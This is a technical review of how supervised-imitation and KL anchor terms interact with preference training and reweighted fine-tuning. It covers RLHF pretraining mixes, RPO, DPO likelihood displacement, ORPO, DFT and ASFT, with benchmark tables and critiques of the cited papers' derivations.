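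The likely reason is that the KL penalty measures distance only on the policy's responses to customer prompts. Questions about a supplied text were only 2.6% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset, so a loss of reading comprehension would rarely have increased the penalty. Fernando and colleagues make the same argument about the KL anchor in DPO.

Pretraining text also differs from demonstrations as an anchor. A demonstration is a response to the kind of prompt on which the policy earns reward, so the imitation and reward terms compete for the same probability whenever the demonstrated response is not the best one. A pretraining document has no prompt, and nobody selected it as an example of good behaviour. It affects responses to customers only through the parameters that all inputs share, and so preserves abilities that help to predict ordinary text. Consistent with this, adding the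 pretraining term made little difference to how often people preferred the model's responses.

Ordinary text also contains things that developers want a model to unlearn. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 19% of questions. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx raised it only to 29%. At 175 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with PPO at 75% and PPO-ptx at 69%.

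The pretraining term made training less sensitive to the learning rate. In tests on the two smaller models, every run without it diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008. The term also doubled the training time, and it slowed drift but did not stop it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained for twice as long, scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Even with the pretraining term, the KL anchor was still necessary. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

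### Deriving an SFT loss from an uncertain reward

Ouyang and colleagues found their remedy by experiment. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead derives an imitation term from the assumption that the learned reward may be wrong. It uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded comparisons under a reward function r.

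Many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well but disagree about responses that the dataset does not cover. Ordinary training picks one of them and maximises it, which can lead the policy to responses whose reward that function overestimates. Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data. Their objective is to choose π to maximise

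the minimum over r of { η × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) },

where y comes from the policy and y₀ from a fixed baseline policy. The minimisation acts as an adversary. It looks for a reward function that makes the policy look worse than the baseline, but L(r) grows if that function contradicts the comparisons. The weight η sets how much the first part counts against the second.

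The baseline is needed because comparisons measure only differences in reward. It also leads to imitation, because a policy identical to the baseline has an average reward difference of zero under every possible r, so the adversary cannot make it look worse than the baseline.

Four steps turn this into a loss that a training program can minimise:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if the set of reward functions satisfies certain conditions, for example if it is compact and convex.
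2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed r, the best policy is the exponential tilt π_r = π_ref × exp(r/β)/Z, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. What remains is to minimise η × average of [β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)] + L(r) over r.
3. Write the reward in terms of the policy. Rearranging the tilt gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. In the bracket from step 2, log Z cancels and leaves −β log π_r(y₀|x) plus a term that does not depend on the policy.
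4. Make the same substitution in L(r). Since L depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, log Z cancels again, and L becomes the DPO loss.

The result is

loss = DPO loss + ηβ × average of −log π(y₀|x).

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the second term is the SFT loss on those responses, with λ = ηβ. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

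Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison in which A beat B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B has probability 0, no matter how the policy divides the rest between A and C. A policy that gives A and C probability 0.5 each is therefore optimal for DPO, but its expected reward is only 0.5. Adding any positive amount of SFT loss makes giving A probability 1 the only optimum. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a more extreme example of the problem with DPO alone, in which a policy has zero DPO loss while giving probability 0.2 to the preferred response and 0.8 to a response outside the pair.

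The SFT term helps here because C is a bad response. If C's true reward were 2, the DPO policy would get a reward of 1.5 and the RPO policy 1, but the comparison data would be the same. Using the term therefore means assuming that responses outside the data are worse than the preferred ones.

#### The coverage condition and the guarantee

The guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy π_c that the data cover well enough. Liu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C, the largest value over all candidate reward functions of

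(average error in how much better π_c's responses are than the baseline's) / (root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs).

If C is small, a reward function that is accurate on the dataset is also accurate on π_c's responses. If the dataset contains nothing like those responses, C may be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee relative to π_c. The condition is fairly weak because the data need not cover bad responses.

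With N comparisons, rewards between 0 and R, and both η and β shrinking in proportion to 1/√N, the true reward of the learned policy falls short of π_c's by at most

[√6 × (1 + e^R)² × (C² + 1) × ι + 4 × KL(π_c‖π_ref)] / (4√N)

with high probability. Here ι grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward functions. Four times as much data roughly halves the bound.

The factor (1 + e^R)² can make the bound very loose. If C and ι are both 1 and the KL term is zero, then for R = 1, meaning people never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time, the bound falls below R after about 290 comparisons. For R = 5, where preferences can reach 99%, it takes about 30 million. The larger of the two datasets in the experiments had about 60,000 prompts. The theorem also assumes an exact solution over a suitable set of reward functions, which training a neural network does not provide.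 For both reasons, the theorem supports the form of the loss more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much the loss helps.

#### Results for RPO

Liu and colleagues compared DPO and RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, keeping all other settings the same. MT-Bench is a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward longer responses.

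| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

All the differences favour RPO, but most are small. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, RPO won 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure is based on 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from 50%.

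In a separate test on Gemma, Liu and colleagues averaged the SFT loss over the tokens of each response and gave it a weight of 0.2. RPO reached 49.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DPO reached 45.3%. Both scored 54.2% on a basic programming test. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, RPO scored 49.8% and DPO 50.0%.

Liu and colleagues support their claim that RPO reduces over-optimisation by reporting that preferred responses kept a much higher log-probability than under DPO. The SFT term directly maximises this log-probability, so the result shows that the term works as designed, not that the policy exploited errors in the reward less often. A direct test would track a separate measure of true reward as the policy changes, as Gao and colleagues did.

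### Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the log-probability of the preferred response rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on how both probabilities tend to go to zero. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

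The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely. The preferred response can become less likely because the responses share parameters. If every response had its own logit, a DPO step on one pair would raise the preferred logit and lower the rejected one by the same amount, and the preferred response would always become more likely.

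A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a vector for that token and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. Suppose the possible answers and their vectors are "No" (1, 0.3), "Never" (1.2, −0.5), and "Yes" (−1, 1). If people prefer "No" to "Never", a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−0.2, 0.8). The first coordinate, which separates the two negative answers from "Yes", mostly cancels in the subtraction. A step of size 1 raises the logit of "No" by 0.04 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.64, but it raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.0.

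An SFT step on "No" moves the hidden vector along the vector for "No" minus the probability-weighted average of all three vectors. The table shows both steps for a model that starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The SFT step has a coefficient of 2, which corresponds to λ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 at the start of training.

| Update | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
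| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO step | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| SFT step | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

After the DPO step, "No" is about six times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but both have become less likely and the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. The SFT step alone raises "No" but also raises "Never", because their vectors are similar. Combining the two steps raises "No" and lowers "Never". Changing DPO's β could not achieve this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, β changes the size of the update for each pair, while the SFT term changes its direction.

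Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", so the shift did little harm.

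Preference training meant to make a model safer can instead make it comply with more unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse such requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied.

Their theory predicts which pairs cause the problem. For each response, add up the hidden vectors at all its tokens, and call the sums S⁺ for the preferred response and S⁻ for the rejected one. The score is

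S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²,

and a high value means that the two responses look alike to the model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related effect. One training step on a pair also raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one and had almost no effect on unrelated ones. The paper suggests that this spillover may contribute to the fall.

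### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The largest reported benefit from an added likelihood term comes from mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of its own solutions. An automatic check of the final answer took the place of human preference, so the reward was more reliable than in the experiments above, although a solution could still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, each round had four steps:

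1. The current model generated 30 solutions to each training problem.
2. The training program sorted them into correct and incorrect ones, adding the human-written solution to the correct group so that it was never empty.
3. It formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.
4. It trained the model on the loss below, with the previous round's model as the reference.

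loss = DPO loss − α × log π(y⁺|x) / (number of tokens in y⁺)

The second part is an SFT loss on the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens, with α = 1 as λ. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so the gains came from repeating the procedure as well as from more data.

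Pang and colleagues compared one round of their method with each part of the loss on its own, using the same preferred solutions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO + SFT loss | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

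On GSM8K, combining SFT and DPO did far better than either alone, and better than running them in sequence. The combination scored 73.1% whether or not training started from the SFT model. The other two datasets give weaker support for mixing. On ARC-Challenge, the combination beat sequential training by 1.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it beat SFT alone by only 0.9 points, so imitation alone could account for most of its advantage over DPO there.

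On GSM8K, the log-probabilities matched the pattern in the three-answer example. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred solutions, especially after SFT. SFT raised it, but it raised the log-probability of rejected solutions almost as much. The combined loss raised the log-probability of preferred solutions and lowered that of rejected ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the better accuracy. It cannot be the full explanation, because on MATH, DPO slightly raised the log-probability of preferred solutions, and adding the SFT loss still raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

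Both solutions in a pair usually came from the model itself, so both started with a reasonably high probability. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the SFT loss is necessary when the training responses come from other models.

### ORPO: preference training without a reference model

In RPO and in Pang and colleagues' method, the SFT loss supplements the KL anchor inside DPO. *ORPO* (2024) removes the reference model and merges SFT and preference training into one stage. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference methods, writes its loss as the average of

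−log p(y⁺) − λ × log σ( log[p(y⁺)/(1 − p(y⁺))] − log[p(y⁻)/(1 − p(y⁻))] ),

where p(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The first term is an SFT loss averaged over tokens, and λ multiplies the preference term. A larger λ therefore means less imitation, the reverse of its role in RPO. With no reference model, the SFT term is the only anchor.

The preference term compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities, so a given gap between the preferred and rejected responses requires less suppression of the rejected one. If p(y⁺) is 0.6, p(y⁻) must fall to 0.08 for a log-ratio of 2 between probabilities, but only to 0.17 for the same log-ratio between odds. *ORPO* argues that this matters because SFT and preference training begin together, when the model has not yet adapted to the task, and a harsher penalty would suppress the tokens of rejected responses too much.

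### When the added term helps

The best weight for the SFT term depends on how the loss treats response length. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, note that the combined gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response with strength

β × σ(rejected reward − preferred reward) + α,

where the rewards are DPO's implicit ones, β log(π/π_ref). The first part shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, while α stays fixed. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is at least ten times as strong from the start, and Cho and colleagues warn that it could pull the policy far from the reference model. In their plots of the loss for a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, 1 worked well and 10 let the SFT term dominate.

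That calculation applies when the SFT loss uses the log-probability of a whole response. Pang and colleagues also used β = 0.1 and α = 1, but they divided the SFT loss by the number of tokens. For a 200-token solution, the SFT term then has a strength of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the DPO term at the start of training. Without this division, the same α would make SFT dominant.

Cho and colleagues also examine DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. They find that the loss can still approach its minimum by making the rejected response ever less likely, without making the preferred one likely. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. This limits how much making that response less likely can reduce the loss.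 They prove that if there is a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its initial probability.

On chat tasks, the benefit of an added SFT loss looks small. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO plus an SFT loss on preferred responses, and tried five weights for the SFT loss from 0.01 to 0.5. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. They chose this weight by its AlpacaEval score, so the 1.8-point gain may be an overestimate.

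Yuan and colleagues got a larger gain by correcting a different fault in DPO. When the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, DPO gives the pair little weight once the policy favours that response less strongly, even if the policy still prefers it. Suppose β = 1, the reference model's log-ratio of preferred to rejected is −3 and the policy's is −1. DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.12. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model's log-ratio as zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight to 0.73. HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.8% and a raw win rate of 28.5%.

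The policy gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in 55.9% of pairs after DPO, 56.3% when the SFT loss was added, and 60.4% with HyPO. An SFT loss should do little to improve this ranking if it also raises the likelihood of similar rejected responses, as it did on GSM8K.

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also found that filtering out the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT loss. Their theory shows that the SFT loss counteracts likelihood displacement, but the pairs that cause it remain in the dataset.

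The quality of the preferred responses limits what any of these methods can gain from imitation. "Preferred" means only that a response beat one alternative, and both may have been poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies the common setup where the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model. It proves that the DPO gradient is then close to an SFT gradient on the preferred responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In that setup, an extra SFT loss mostly adds to the imitation that DPO already performs, and the preferred responses limit how well the policy can perform. Once the policy produces better responses than the dataset contains, the SFT loss pulls it back towards worse ones. Training on pretraining text caused a similar problem in the smallest PPO-ptx model, which lost most of the truthfulness that PPO had added.

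## Experiments that reweight demonstrations, with and without an anchor

An ordinary SFT loss weights good and poor demonstrations equally. Changing the weights brings a reward into imitation with little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. The weights can come from a score for each demonstration or from the model's own probabilities. Most recent methods use the model's probabilities, and several experiments test whether they also need an anchor.

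### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression imitates each example in proportion to its reward. It maximises

average over demonstrations of r(x, y) × log π(y|x),

with rewards that are zero or positive. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the special case in which every reward is 1. With pass-or-fail rewards, the method discards the failures and imitates the rest.

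When demonstrations are weighted by reward, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its share of the data times its reward. Suppose A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the demonstrations and earn rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The optimum gives A no probability, B 0.43 and C 0.57, which raises expected reward from 0.35 to 0.79. Maximising reward directly would put all the probability on C and reach 1. The data therefore act as an anchor, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that the policy can make only limited progress before someone has to draw new samples.

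### The hidden reward in SFT

Ordinary SFT is itself a policy gradient with a hidden reward of 1/π(y|x), and the derivation is short. For a prompt with a single demonstration y*, the SFT update follows the gradient of log π(y*). Writing this as a sum over all responses, then multiplying and dividing each term by π(y), gives

∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × (1[y = y*] / π(y)) × ∇ log π(y),

where 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for anything else. The sum is now an average over the policy's own responses, and the factor in brackets is the hidden reward. A demonstration with probability 0.6 has a hidden reward of 1.67, and one with probability 0.1 has a hidden reward of 10.

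Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this makes gradients excessively large on unlikely demonstrations and leads to overfitting. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, call the effect a gradient explosion. Both overstate the effect. A response with probability one in a million has a hidden reward of a million, but the two factors cancel because the policy would sample it only once in a million attempts. SFT never does that sampling. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, derive the gradient on the correct token's logit as 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. The argument is therefore about which tokens SFT favours, not how large its gradients can get.

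### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method of Wu and colleagues, multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token:

DFT loss = −Σ sg[π(y_t)] × log π(y_t).

The sum runs over the tokens of the demonstration, and sg means that the factor is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the gradient of the probability itself, so DFT maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. The gradient on the correct token's logit becomes p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, compared with 0.99 under SFT.

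The policy-gradient derivation applies to whole responses, but the version that works weights each token separately. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability below one in a billion, so weighting by the whole response's probability removes nearly all of the training signal. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whole-response weights left average accuracy at 15.8%, compared with 15.9% for the base model, while token weights raised it to 31.6%.

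Nobody scores the demonstrations in DFT. A wrong solution that the model finds likely counts for more than a correct one that surprises it.

This can create a feedback loop. Suppose A and B are two one-token demonstrations for the same prompt, each making up half of its data. The policy gives A probability 0.6, B 0.1 and other responses 0.3. DFT weights A's loss by 0.6 and B's by 0.1, and the combined gradient is 0.09 on A's logit and 0.015 on B's. After one update of size 1, A's probability rises to 0.64, while B's falls to 0.099 because A's logit grew faster. A then gets a larger weight in the next update. After 100 updates, A has a probability of about 0.96 and B about 0.03. SFT on the same data would bring both to 0.5.

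The loop occurs only if the demonstrations compete. If A and B answered different prompts and shared no parameters, B would pass 0.5 after eight updates. A demonstration that started at 0.001 would still need about 500 updates, compared with four under SFT.

#### Where DFT helps

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, and averaged accuracy over five tests.

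| Model | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

The order reversed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, which does not help when the model has not learned the fact.

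Li and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing tasks on which the base model starts out strong or weak. They measured strength by the average probability the model gives to the training tokens. This was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.50 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters. A loss essentially equivalent to DFT clearly outperformed SFT on mathematics, matched it on medical reasoning and did worse on the puzzles.

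They also trained with ordinary SFT but skipped every token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. This reached 38.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 36.5% for the DFT-like loss and 22.7% for SFT. Most of the benefit in mathematics therefore seems to come from skipping unlikely tokens, and the exact correction for 1/π matters little.

#### How large the advantage is

The size of DFT's advantage depends on the SFT baseline. Gan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, and two of their tests match those of Wu and colleagues.

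| Test | SFT (Wu) | DFT (Wu) | SFT (Gan) | DFT (Gan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 13.0% | 20.9% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 18.8% | 38.1% | 31.3% | 36.4% |

DFT scored about the same in both sets of runs, but SFT did much better in the second. DFT's lead over SFT therefore disappears on Minerva Math and shrinks from 19 points to 5 on AMC 2023. Part of the reason may be that Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which hurts a model that spreads its probability widely. This would hurt DFT less because it concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely.

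Learning rates are another possible confound. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) argues that using one rate for every method is unfair because reweighted losses differ in scale. But Wu and colleagues tried four rates on the 1.5B model, and DFT beat SFT at each, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap in their runs.

### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame DFT's failures on drift and add a KL anchor:

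ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(π_base‖π).

The anchor measures the divergence between the base model's and the trained model's next-token distributions at each position in the demonstrations. The base model comes first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual order in RL penalties, so the anchor works like SFT on the base model's own predictions. This order did better than the usual one in the experiments on medical questions.

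In the example with A and B, the optimum for λ = 0.05 gives A a probability of 0.83, B 0.14 and everything else 0.03. The anchor stops the feedback loop, but it keeps A six times as likely as B, as in the base model, even though the data contain them equally often.

#### What the lower bound can explain

Zhu, Su and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on expected reward, building on Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is 1 for reproducing a demonstration and 0 otherwise. As printed, the bound for SFT is

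expected reward ≥ c × average of log π(y) over rewarded demonstrations,

where c is the probability that a reference distribution, the source of the data, produces a rewarded response. The right side is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The left side is never negative. The inequality therefore holds for every policy, good or bad, and zero would always be at least as tight a bound.

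The derivation begins with something more informative. It writes expected reward as an average over the reference distribution of π/π_ref times the reward, then applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the ratio. This gives

expected reward ≥ c × (1 + average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]).

The proof then drops the terms that do not depend on π. This leaves the gradient unchanged but makes the bound useless as an estimate. If the reference distribution assigns probability 0.2 to the only correct response and training raises that probability to 0.5, the full bound is 0.38, while the printed bound, without those terms, is −0.14.

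The dropped terms also affect the paper's main theorem, which states that DFT has a strictly tighter bound than SFT whenever the policy's probabilities vary across demonstrations. The proof removes different constants from the two bounds before comparing them. With the constants restored, either bound can be tighter. In the example with A and B, the true expected reward is 0.70, the SFT bound is 0.29 and the DFT bound is 0.64, so DFT's bound is tighter. But if two demonstrations make up 90% and 10% of the data and the policy matches those proportions exactly, the SFT bound equals the true value of 1 and the DFT bound is 0.93.

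Even a correct ranking would be little evidence about test accuracy, since the reward in the bound is for copying a demonstration. Zhu, Su and colleagues cite final accuracy as evidence of tightness, but accuracy doesn't measure the gap between a bound and the reward. The bound motivates reweighting, but the case for the anchor rests on the experiments, because subtracting a KL penalty makes any lower bound looser and gives no reason why an anchor should raise the reward.

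#### Results on medicine and mathematics

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B for medical multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics, with λ = 0.05. The figures are average accuracies over three medical tests or five mathematics tests.

| Task and number of examples | Base | SFT | SFT + KL | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.4% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
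| Medicine, 30,000 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.4% | 35.7% | 31.9% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 27.8% | 28.8% |
| Mathematics, 30,000 | 12.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 12.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 30.5% |

In mathematics, reweighting accounts for most of the gain, and the anchor adds one percentage point at 10,000 examples and more at 100,000. At 30,000, DFT and ASFT tie, although the published averages put DFT slightly ahead. Some of those averages don't match the individual test scores, so the averages for ASFT at 30,000 examples (27.6%) and DFT at 100,000 (26.8%) are recalculated here.

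The medical results are harder to explain. With 10,000 examples, the KL anchor alone made SFT worse and reweighting alone (DFT) took the model below its starting point, yet combining the two (ASFT) gained more than 10 points. The measured drift fits the paper's account, since DFT moved far from the base model and ASFT did not. But anchored SFT also did poorly, so limiting drift is not enough. One possible reason is that the same anchor weight λ has a different effect in the two losses. For a token with probability 0.1, the SFT gradient is 0.9 and the DFT gradient is 0.09, so the anchor is ten times as strong relative to the DFT gradient as it is relative to the SFT gradient.

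The medical gain also depends on the model. LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023, started not far above the 25% that guessing would score on four-option questions. Zhu, Su and colleagues repeated the 10,000-example test on other models:

| Model | Base | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 60.0% | 45.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5% | 68.1% | 56.0% | 69.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 53.3% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 55.4% |
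| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.9% | 33.8% | 71.6% | 78.6% |

ASFT ranked first in every comparison, but on Qwen2.5-7B it mainly kept performance from falling. SFT cut the accuracy of the 72B model by more than half, which looks more like a failed run than a fair baseline. The paper also gives two averages for DFT on LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 examples, 29.2% and 26.0%, without explaining the difference, so gaps of two or three points may be noise.

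On LLaMA-2-7B, ASFT almost matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples and scores responses. DAPO reached 42.3% but took 21.6 hours to train, compared with 0.65 hours for ASFT. The anchor needs a second copy of the model, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version of ASFT that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%.

### A KL anchor against an SFT anchor

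Zhu, Su and colleagues also replaced the KL term with α times the ordinary SFT loss, which needs no reference model. They tried seven values of α from 0.01 to 10.

In mathematics, the SFT anchor was competitive for α between 0.05 and 0.5. Accuracy fell from 27.5% at α = 0.01 to 16.8% at α = 10, which is almost exactly the score of plain SFT. This drop is expected because the combined gradient on a token's logit is (p + α)(1 − p), so a large α outweighs the reweighting. On medical questions, the SFT anchor fluctuated between 34% and 37%, better than DFT alone but well below ASFT. The KL anchor did better and was more stable over the whole range.

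The SFT term pulls the policy toward the demonstrations, while the KL term keeps it close to the base model. In the example with A and B, adding any amount of SFT loss to DFT moves the optimum to the data proportions of 0.5 each, whereas the KL anchor keeps the base model's ratio of six to one. Because the SFT term used the same demonstrations that DFT was reweighting, it mostly restored weight to the tokens that DFT had downweighted and could not protect anything the demonstrations lacked. The ablation therefore favours a KL anchor over more imitation of the new data, but it does not test an SFT anchor on separate data, such as the pretraining text in InstructGPT.

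### Replications and rival methods

Gan and colleagues re-ran ASFT and DFT as baselines for their own method. The two baselines' average scores on six mathematics tests are less favourable to the anchor.

| Model | Base | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 53.6% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36.6% | 40.0% | 40.8% | 36.7% |

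ASFT performed best on one model but worse than plain SFT on the other two. Researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own method, and the best λ may differ between models. Even so, the results contradict the claim that ASFT consistently outperforms both SFT and DFT.

Importance-weighted SFT, from Qin and Springenberg, weights each demonstration by π/π_ref, the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and a reference model assign to it. If the reference is the starting model, every weight begins at 1, so an unlikely demonstration initially counts as much as any other. Its relative weight can still fall later if the policy's probabilities for other demonstrations grow by a larger factor. Wu and colleagues compared the method with DFT on five models. DFT scored higher on four, while importance weighting scored higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 39.6% to 37.2%.

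Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use PPO's clipping instead. Their method gives every demonstrated token an advantage of 1 and stops raising the token's probability once it exceeds 1.28 times the probability under a recent copy of the policy. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly limits the SFT gradient outside a trust region.

Most of the gain came from refreshing the reference model during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 11.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It reached only 13.0% with the reference fixed at the initial model, compared with 22.5% when the reference was refreshed every four steps.

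Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained models on long reasoning examples and measured their accuracy on mathematics and on seven tests in other areas. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal SFT scored 47.0% on mathematics and 61.3% on the other tests, while SFT scored 48.0% and 57.9%. Adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help on either, which is consistent with the results of Zhu, Su and colleagues.

The largest difference was in following precise instructions, where SFT lowered the score from 73.9% to 54.4% and proximal SFT kept it at 73.0%. But SFT with a quarter of the learning rate scored 68.9%, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell by less than a point. Lowering the learning rate therefore gave much of the apparent benefit of clipping.

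In the same experiments, DFT ended at 10.7% on AIME 2024, slightly below the untrained model, while SFT reached 22.1%. Wu and colleagues, using a related set of long solutions, had found that DFT beat SFT by nine points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The studies used different starting models and length limits. DFT may be slow to teach a longer style of reasoning to a model that rarely writes "wait" or "alternatively", because it gives low-probability tokens little weight. Such words were among the tokens that proximal SFT clipped most often, but neither study tested this explanation.

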